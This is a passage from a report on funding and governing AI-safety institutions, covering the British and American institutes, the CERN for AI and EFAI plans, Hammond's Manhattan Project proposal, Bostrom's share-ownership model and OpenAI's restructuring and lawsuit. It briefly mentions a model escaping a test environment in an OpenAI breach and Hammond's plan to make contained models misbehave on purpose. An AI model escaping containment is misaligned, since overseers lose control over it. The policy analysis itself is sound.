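When a donor hires researchers away from Britain's public institute, the loss is smaller for the world than for Britain, since the researchers are still working on alignment. But the institute needs someone to supervise the dozens of alignment projects it has already funded, and the best candidates can easily earn more elsewhere. A donor who hires from a public institute would be sensible to help pay for training replacements.

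### America's institute

The American institute had less money and went through a much harder change of government. Joe Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. Congress let the laboratory spend up to $10 million on it in 2024 but never passed a law to make it permanent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release.

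Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Lutnick renamed the institute but left much of its work unchanged. Its staff still had to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical weapons. They also had to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered too burdensome for American companies. The institute had less room to study wider questions about the harm AI might do to society.

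In 2026 the centre was renamed again, to CAISSI, and its staff began reporting to the White House. Being closer to the president might give the testers more influence, or it might make it easier for his advisers to suppress an awkward result. The centre currently has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Its $10 million a year would pay for around fourteen people if it spent as much per person as the 60-person alignment institute.

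A law might have protected the American institute, but the British one survived without legal protection because the Labour government wanted to keep it. Founders who rely on public money should therefore seek support from the opposition as well as from the minister who signs the agreement.

### Yearly budgets and pay scales

Most parliaments approve spending one year at a time, and a ministry often loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year. An institute that can't be sure of next year's budget has trouble offering a researcher a five-year post. It also pays more for computing. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour on a short contract and $2 on a three-year one. An institute with 300 GPUs would save about $2.6 million a year by signing the longer contract, but would still owe the remaining payments if parliament cut its funding.

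Multi-year agreements make funding more secure, though often less than they appear to. A Canadian funding agreement can cover several years, but each payment normally depends on Parliament approving the money. In Germany, parliament can authorise a ministry to make binding commitments for later years, which gives the recipient more security.

An institute is safest when it receives its money in advance. Canada did this in 1997, when it gave C$800 million to the new Canada Foundation for Innovation, an independent body that pays for research equipment. Canada's auditor general later objected that Parliament had too little control over the large sums it had given to such foundations. The objection was fair, because a government that pays everything at the start can't do much if the work goes badly. For that reason, most finance ministries will rarely agree to do this.

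Pay scales cause trouble because they tie salary to rank. A government machine-learning engineer who manages no one may rank well below a department head, but an AI company would pay her several times what the department head earns. Exceptions need approval from people who worry that newspapers will report them and that other civil servants will ask for the same. For several years in Britain, a salary of £150,000 or more required special approval from the Treasury, which may be why the institute's top pay stopped at £145,000. Most American federal salaries stop just below $200,000.

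An allowance like Britain's works up to a point, as long as the finance ministry raises it as market salaries rise. American agencies can also borrow people from universities and some non-profits for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the home employer often keeps paying part of the salary. For the most expensive researchers, a government can more easily give a grant to an outside body that sets its own pay, though ministers may still object if that body uses public money to pay someone $930,000.

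### Elections and national benefit

A new minister can change an institute without closing it, by leaving the director's job empty, forbidding research on a subject or moving the staff to another office. Each of these is easier than persuading a parliament to abolish the institute. Statutory independence makes such interference harder because a law can fix the institute's purpose and specify who may dismiss its director. ARIA's ten years of protection from dissolution would cover at least one general election and probably two.

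The law protects ARIA's existence but not its budget, so a hostile government could keep it open with almost no money. A law also takes years to pass, as ARIA's history shows, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects superintelligence before the end of the decade. On that timeline, Britain's approach of starting the institute first and considering legislation later makes more sense, if the institute has other income. LawZero has similar protection because several donors and the governments of Canada and Germany support it. It would lose all its public funding only if both governments withdrew at about the same time.

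Ministers ask for benefits at home because they have to explain to voters why their taxes should pay for research that everyone in the world can use. Canadians also have reason to be wary because the American company ServiceNow bought Bengio's previous venture, the Montréal startup Element AI, for $230 million in 2020. LawZero has no shares for a foreign company to buy, and the computers it uses will be in Canada.

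These demands can make the research worse. An office in Berlin will help LawZero recruit in Europe, but it splits a young team between two continents, which makes daily contact harder. A promise to use local suppliers can raise the price of computing. A government could reduce these problems by asking instead for early access to the results, training places for its own researchers or help with testing the models its ministries use. The Alignment Project went further by funding work in eight countries, though its grants were probably too small for many voters to notice.

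If ministers insist on something more visible, the institute should agree to a short list of manageable obligations, such as an office with ten employees, before it takes the money. A promise to create a domestic AI industry could take over the whole institution.

### Secrecy

Public institutes are subject to some rules that require them to disclose information and others that forbid it. Freedom of information laws let journalists and competitors request an agency's documents. These laws generally exempt commercial secrets and national security information, but an AI company may still hesitate to share details of an unreleased model. Parliament exempted ARIA from such requests, and critics complained that this left the public with too little control over ARIA's spending.

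Security rules restrict who can work on a project and what they can publish. Britain's institute requires its staff to pass background checks, and stricter clearances usually require several years of residence in the country. That excludes many good foreign researchers or delays their start. An institute whose staff have seen classified intelligence or a company's unreleased model may also need permission to publish what they learned. At worst, staff who find a serious danger can tell only the minister and the company concerned.

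Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would help people who want to make one. A proof about a training method doesn't need the same protection, and researchers can work on it without a security clearance. A government that wants both kinds of work can keep the dangerous tests inside a secure institute and pay an outside body for the theory. Staff in the secure institute should know in advance who can block a publication, on what grounds, and how long the decision may take.

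## Funding a public laboratory at frontier scale

None of the public institutes described so far has the money to train a model as capable as the best commercial ones. Some researchers and politicians want governments to fund a laboratory that could. They argue that countries without advanced models of their own will depend on foreign companies, and that companies in a hurry won't solve the hardest safety problems. They usually compare such a laboratory to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

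### A "CERN for AI"

The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years (€31.5 billion in their detailed estimate) on a laboratory meant mainly to make AI trustworthy. They wanted it to rival the leading companies' computing power by 2026, and thought this would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips.

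| Item | Main assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between them | A percentage added to the price of the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
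| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion. This hardly affects the total, because hardware and buildings make up more than three-quarters of it.

The laboratory would keep its chips on no more than five campuses, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly and distance slows that exchange. Most member states would therefore get no campus, although governments usually want a visible share of any European project.

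Juijn and colleagues don't expect Europe to beat American companies at their own methods, so they would have the laboratory run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as combining neural networks with formal logic or working out what happens inside a model. They would also let it train large models of the current kind, to earn money and gain experience. The two kinds of work would compete for the same chips. If ten programmes split the chips equally, each would get 20,000 superchips, half the number the plan puts on a single campus to match the models companies were developing in 2024.

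A year later, the think tank's *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) suggested how to govern the laboratory. EU members would set it up with close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each country would appoint one political representative to the board. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would appoint the director and approve important releases, but it would stay out of daily decisions, because countries might otherwise favour projects that helped their own industries. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board.

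Membership would have two tiers. Full members would pay more, vote, and get access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would get access only to less sensitive research and to products that run in the cloud, so they would never hold a copy of the model.

The laboratory would publish some models and license others to trusted companies. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also proposes that it give participating countries and companies datasets, research and dividends, though the original CERN pays no dividends.

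Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies, sell applications, and set its own salaries. It is also quicker to create than an organisation like CERN, which needs its own treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

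EuroHPC's record on hiring is less encouraging. It chose restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require, and it missed its recruitment target. It had 36 employees at the end of 2023, and a CERN for AI would need more than eighty times as many.

### What Europe has funded

By early December 2026 the EU had paid for a lot of shared computing but had not created a CERN for AI. It had 19 "AI factories", centres linked to supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can get computing time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. In July the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited bids for seven much larger "gigafactories". It wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

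The gigafactories have roughly the budget that the think tank wanted for its laboratory. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* puts it at up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. But the money will be divided among several consortia, which have to cover their running costs by selling computing services. The EU and national governments get computing time in proportion to what they paid, and they could pass it on to a public laboratory.

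Most of the public money is also uncertain. The Commission plans to contribute about €5 billion but can commit only about €1 billion from its current budget. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which member states are still negotiating.

In June 2026 the Commission also chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* points out that the Commission chose a single winner and has no fallback if the consortium fails.

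The project closest to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). A consortium of states would own a non-profit laboratory, which would hire researchers and divide computing time among projects. Its founders want it to study models of the physical world, new training methods and AI for science. They favour open science but also hope for new companies, and they have not yet decided how to license the results. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

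EFAI's founders value its first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of this isn't cash. The private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* notes that nobody has said how much cash the laboratory will receive. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* names the partners as AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, part of a German retail group.

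The seven governments are also considering whether to reserve 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 GPUs running all year.

That is nearly three times as many chips as budgeted above for the 200-person laboratory, but only about 3% of the 400,000 in the CERN for AI plan. EFAI could test new ideas at a useful scale, but it couldn't train a rival to the best commercial models unless it found a far cheaper way to train them.

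In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) complains that the European Commission often builds its headline figures from money it has already committed. Of the €200 billion for AI that it announced in February 2025, €50 billion came largely from existing programmes and €150 billion was a conditional pledge by private investors. She doubts that all the private money was additional, since investors were already investing more in European AI. A laboratory's founders therefore need to know how much of an announced sum is newly promised cash and computing time.

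### American plans

The economist Samuel Hammond wanted the US government to take charge of only the riskiest work. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed requiring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to enter a joint venture. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee it.

Hammond divided AI development into three levels of risk. Companies could keep selling products based on existing models without interference. To build something a little more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the model's parameters private. The largest training runs could take place only in secure government data centres disconnected from outside networks. The project would also let academics study the inside of large models and train models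 for the government's own use.

Hammond also wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could justify commercially, and to deliberately make some of them misbehave, so that researchers could see dangers years before such models became cheap enough to sell. He accepts that this might create a superintelligence, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. His argument depends on keeping the models contained. A physically disconnected data centre would be much harder to escape from than the test environment in OpenAI's July 2026 breach, but the people working inside it could still make mistakes.

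The plan has also become much more expensive. Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough and noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, so $24 billion would have paid for 120 such runs. In 2026 the same sum would cover about two years of research computing at Anthropic.

A more extreme possibility is that the government takes over the development of AGI and runs it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. She describes one possible route, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to reserve so much computing hardware that companies can't train frontier models themselves. Whether the law allows this is disputed. She then proposes seven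 safety features:

1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. They also have a protected way to dissent.
2. Both staff and leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage requires a positive argument that it is safe.
3. Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or block new training runs.
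4. Auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and prepares for crises, such as the theft of a model or an attempt to seize power from within.
6. Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty that limits AI.
7. The board sets limits on how much authority AI systems have when they do the research themselves.

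The board is probably the most important of these, because leaders who want to win a race can ignore a report more easily than a legal veto. It is also the hardest to establish. Congress never passed a law to protect the much smaller American testing institute, and a president who thought the country was racing China might resist giving scientists a veto.

The idea has drawn some official interest in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing it to the Manhattan Project in his order. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. Neither the mission nor CAISSI's move to the White House in 2026 puts the training of frontier models under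 government control.

### Why the originals worked

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because large particle accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. An accelerator is easy to share because thousands of physicists can study the same collisions, and one country's discovery takes nothing away from another's. No company sells particle collisions, so CERN can publish its results without harming a member's industry, and it doesn't have to outbid businesses that do the same work. Its equipment also lasts for decades. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and physicists plan to use an upgraded version into the 2040s.

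The Manhattan Project had one customer, a government at war that would pay almost anything. The government controlled the supply of uranium and owned the main factories. Companies did much of the work, but they had no other buyer for an atomic bomb. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium plant, took a profit of one dollar. Success was also easy to judge, because it depended on whether the bomb exploded.

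AI researchers can share computers as physicists share CERN's accelerators, but the comparison with CERN mostly fails otherwise. Companies already sell AI to millions of customers, and they offer researchers company shares that no public laboratory can match. Useful results are worth money, which gives member countries a reason to quarrel over who may use them. Even CERN has gone to a private company, Mistral AI, for help with a large AI model for physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. No one has a test that would show a very capable model to be trustworthy, so a public laboratory might never know when its work was finished.

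The two precedents also took opposite approaches to secrecy. CERN publishes its results and employs people from many countries, while the Manhattan Project hid its work even from most of Congress. A frontier AI laboratory would want to publish its safety research and protect its models from theft, but doing both is difficult when the same people work on the research and the models.

### Buying shares instead

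The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks states might do better to invest in existing AI companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares in one or more companies developing AGI. Each company's home government would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it.

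The shares could carry different voting rights. For example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with ten votes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. A single country's holding could be capped at 20%. To discourage its home government from seizing it, the company could put data centres abroad and give several foreign governments cryptographic keys. If too many of those governments stopped sending approval, the data centres would shut down.

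Bostrom argues that relying on investor-owned companies would be faster than setting up a new international body, because the companies and the laws on shareholding already exist. Private investors would also supply most of the money. A CERN for AI would need huge public funds, might move too slowly, and would have trouble keeping secrets because its staff would come from many countries. An American Manhattan Project for AI would leave out 95.8% of the world's population and could concentrate a dangerous amount of power in one government.

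Bostrom supports the point about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. By the same method, a CERN for AI would score about 0.93, because its proposed founding members have roughly 7% of the world's people. His argument from inequality is therefore weaker against the European CERN for AI than against the American project. The coefficient also treats a vote and a company share as the same kind of influence, although a poor person in a member country would have some say over a public laboratory and almost none over a company.

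Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have little influence and that the home government might restrict exports of the best models. Foreign shareholders could then collect dividends and still be refused the technology, which is a serious problem for a minister who wants technological independence. Most of the tax would also go to the home country, and other countries might see an organisation run by governments as more legitimate.

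Shares in Anthropic would also give Europe little control. At $1.15 to the euro, the €31.5 billion for a CERN for AI would have bought just under 2% of the company at its share price on 1 December 2026. Europe could sell that stake later, perhaps at a profit, but couldn't use it to decide how Anthropic trained its models. A government gets more influence per euro by investing in a smaller domestic company, as Canada may with Cohere.

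### Could a public laboratory keep up?

The European plan would cost €10.5 billion a year, or about $12 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. The laboratory's yearly budget would be under 2% of that, or about six days' spending.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the companies use many of their data centres to serve customers. Anthropic's research computing, estimated above, is a better benchmark. In early 2026 it cost about as much per year as the whole laboratory would, so Europe could have afforded to compete with one frontier lab for a while. But the European budget was fixed for three years, and Anthropic's spending on research computing had grown fivefold in a year.

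Suppose the laboratory matches the leaders' computing power on its first day and buys no more. If the leaders' computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the laboratory has 1/*g*ᵗ of what they have.

| Growth in the leaders' computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
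| Triples each year | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Grows fivefold each year | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Petropoulos and colleagues say that AI chips last about four years on average. Even with the slowest growth in the table, the laboratory would fall far behind before its chips wore out. It could rent them to companies and universities, as its designers suggest, but older chips rent for less. To keep up with leaders who double their computing power every year, the laboratory would need eight times as much after three years. Better chips would lower the cost, but probably not enough to keep the budget level.

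Some European experts want to go much further than one laboratory. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager has called for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). For scale, 15% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 is about $109 billion, roughly three times the budget for all the gigafactories.

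Supporters of the plan, including Petropoulos and colleagues, reply that new methods give newcomers a chance. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively few resources. They may be right, but companies with more chips can copy a published method and use it on a larger scale. The DeepSeek example is a better argument for a laboratory like EFAI, which looks for new methods, than for spending €13 billion on chips to match companies that will soon have many more.

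### One more racer

Anyone who thinks AI companies are already moving too fast has a reason to oppose a public competitor. As Bostrom points out, a CERN for AI would not close any company or stop a powerful country from starting its own project. Doing either would take a binding agreement between all the states capable of building such systems, and he doubts they are willing to make one. His example is Intelsat, an international consortium that began building a satellite network in the 1960s. Its members held shares and voted partly according to how much they invested, but the Soviet Union still built a rival network.

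A strong public laboratory would make it riskier for the leading company to pause for safety tests, because one more competitor could overtake it. A weak laboratory would do little to speed up the race, since companies could ignore it, but it would not give Europe the independence that supporters of the European plan want.

Under the plan, the laboratory would explore different methods and have no shareholders demanding growth. That would help, but the laboratory would still depend partly on income from licences, and its political backers might also want speed. On 30 November 2026 an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A director hired to meet that deadline would find it hard to stop a promising training run.

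A centralised American project might have the advantage of replacing several competing companies with a single developer, which could stop and test if it had a long lead. But China would probably see it as a military programme and speed up its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to be ready to give up the race if they find they can't make AGI safe. Giving up would be very difficult for a government that had taken over an industry in order to win.

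EFAI carries much less of this risk at its present size, and governments could expand it gradually if the research went well. Before letting it train a frontier model, they would need to agree on who could stop the training and what evidence would justify stopping it. They are more likely to agree while the laboratory is small than after they have spent €25 billion on chips and buildings.

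## Choosing the legal form and who controls it

An institution's legal form determines who can replace its directors, rewrite its purpose or take it to court. It also limits where the institution can get money. OpenAI began as a charity, which could not sell shares, and changed its form because it wanted more capital than donors would give. The Future of Humanity Institute never had a legal form of its own, so Oxford University could close it without asking the institute's donors.

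### Six forms compared

The table gives the usual rules. The private forms follow American law, and the rules for a public benefit corporation are those of Delaware, where many large American companies register. Founders can change some of these rules in the charter.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who can change the purpose | Who can sue over the purpose | How it raises capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
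| University centre | The university, which may allow only an advisory board | The university, within the terms of its gifts | Attorney general, and in some states a donor with a written agreement | Gifts and grants paid to the university |
| Independent charity | Usually the existing directors | The directors, though earlier gifts keep their old purpose | Attorney general, directors and some donors | Gifts, grants and loans |
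| Endowed institute | Trustees choose their successors | Often only a court, if the founding deed fixes the purpose | Attorney general, trustees, and in many states the person who created the trust | Investment income and new gifts |
| Charity that owns a company | The charity's directors appoint the company's | The charity's directors, under the attorney general's supervision | Attorney general for the charity, shareholders for the company | The company sells shares or borrows |
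| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | The directors and a majority of shareholder votes | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | Sells shares or borrows |
| Public body | Ministers, unless a law says otherwise | Ministers or parliament | People whom a decision affects, on limited grounds | The state budget |

Because a charity has no owners, nobody can buy it, which protects its purpose, but outsiders also can't vote out a bad board. The directors usually choose their own successors and can often amend the stated purpose. Money the charity has already received must generally still be spent on its original purpose, an obligation that lawyers call a charitable trust even when the charity is a corporation. To spend old gifts on something new, the directors normally need the consent of a court or the state attorney general, who supervises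 charities on the public's behalf. In England the Charity Commission has a similar role.

A public benefit corporation is much easier to finance but also easier to divert from its purpose. Its directors must balance that public purpose against shareholders' interests, but the law lets them decide how, and the people the purpose is meant to help can't sue if the directors get it wrong. Founders can add their own protections. For example, Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created a trust in 2023 whose members own no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors.

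An institute that mainly pays researchers rarely needs a company. Founders who hope to train advanced models have a harder choice, and they should make it before they accept gifts, unlike OpenAI's founders, who made it afterwards.

### How OpenAI changed form

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. By OpenAI's own account, donors eventually gave about $130.5 million, or 13% of the pledged amount. Co-founder Elon Musk gave $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

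Within two years the founders concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donors would pay for. Musk agreed that OpenAI needed another source of money. In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

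In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the charity's control. It argued that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and could not hire the best researchers without offering them something like shares. It capped profits to keep some of the gains for the public. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

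The compute argument was right about the cost of competing. At the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's research computing, all the donations OpenAI ever received would pay for about four days. But the argument assumed that a charity concerned with AI safety had to build the most advanced models itself. If OpenAI had chosen to study other people's models, it could have run on donations, as METR and Redwood Research do. Its founders did not want to do this because OpenAI would have had much less influence over the technology.

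The charity's board had the legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Altman, and on 17 November 2023 four of its six directors did so. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave few details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

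A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. That authority was of little use to them, because a company is worth very little to the charity that owns it if all the staff can leave to work for an investor within a week, and the employees knew this. Anyone relying on a charity's control of a company should ask what would happen to the staff and the computing contracts once the board used its power.

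In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and giving the charity that controlled it shares in place of control. Former employees and other charities objected. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. The board refused, but the bid made it harder for the charity to give up control at a low price. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control.

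OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, an exchange of the old profit rights for ordinary shares, on 28 October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, while employees and other investors had the rest. The attorneys general let the exchange go ahead on conditions, including these:

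- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other foundation director also had to be someone with no seat on the company's board.
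- OpenAI must give notice before making significant changes to its governance.

These terms are much more precise than any OpenAI's early donors are known to have had in writing. But the two boards can still share most of their members, who would then be supervising themselves. The conditions also don't prevent staff from threatening to quit, as they did in 2023, because an attorney general can't order them to stay.

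It is also hard to say whether the charity got a fair price. The caps were designed for the case where OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, and the charity would then have owned most of the gains. It exchanged that claim for a fixed share that is worth a great deal even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Investors might not have supplied the money to reach either outcome if the caps had stayed in place.

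### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had used his $38 million to build a for-profit venture that abandoned the charity's mission. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and the 2025 restructuring reversed, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

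In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI tried to have claims of breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) dismissed before trial. The dispute still reached a jury in Oakland, California, in 2026. OpenAI's lawyers told the jurors that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

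They also argued that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so his 2024 filing could cover only harm after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. The cut-off for a third claim was November 2021. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early workings to know much sooner. His own proposals from 2018 are unlikely to have helped him.

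On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the questions about timing and never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the case doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its promises to donors.

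Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, but no ruling had appeared by early December 2026. His company xAI filed a separate appeal with the same court in July, which concerns trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, expects the judges in Musk's charity case to consider only a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, another trial would be likely.

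### What a donor can enforce

A donor who makes an unrestricted gift has almost no legal power over it afterwards. Under the traditional American rule, only the attorney general can enforce a completed gift to a charity, partly to protect charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors.

Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, but not consistently. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court refused to let a foundation sue a university that had closed the nursing school its scholarships supported. In 2001 a New York appeal court let a donor's widow sue a hospital that planned to sell the building his gift had bought for treating alcoholism. Many states also allow the creator of a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. A donor who wants the right to sue should write it into the agreement and check that the state's courts will respect it.

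The wording of the purpose matters as much as the right to sue. A promise to benefit humanity is nearly impossible to enforce, since a company selling a popular chatbot can argue that it does that. A judge can check whether the institution kept a promise to publish all results within a year, or never to transfer research staff to a for-profit company. The agreement can also name another charity to receive the remaining money if the institution breaks the promise. This gives that charity a reason to monitor the institution, and the gift stays charitable because none of the money returns to the donor.

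Deadlines for suing are a particular problem when an institution changes gradually. OpenAI changed in steps over a decade, and a donor might reasonably have waited after each one to see how serious it was. The verdict against Musk suggests that a donor who waits can lose the right to sue. A donor who sees a worrying change should object in writing and ask the institution to sign an agreement that pauses the deadline while they negotiate.

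Few donors could afford a lawsuit like Musk's, and his motives were open to attack because he owned a competitor. The University of Western Australia's commentary concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of non-profits. Attorneys general have a much clearer right to act, though they have thousands of charities to supervise. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit. Yet the two attorneys general negotiated binding conditions, while Musk got nothing in court. A donor worried about a large American charity may do better to send the evidence to the state attorney general than to sue.

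### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave to Oxford. That part paid for a few people for three years. As a unit of the Faculty of Philosophy, the institute depended on the university to employ its staff and accept its grants.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, promised the Future of Humanity Institute up to £13.3 million. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called this the largest donation in the faculty's history. The donors committed £6 million at the start and made up to £7.3 million more depend on recruiting staff, which the faculty could forbid. Two years later the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money,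 and much of the grant remained unspent.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Oxford has never explained its decision in any detail.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes faults on both sides. The researchers found the university's procedures so slow that they invented a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into their account. When researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, a donor offered the money. The university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never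 happened.

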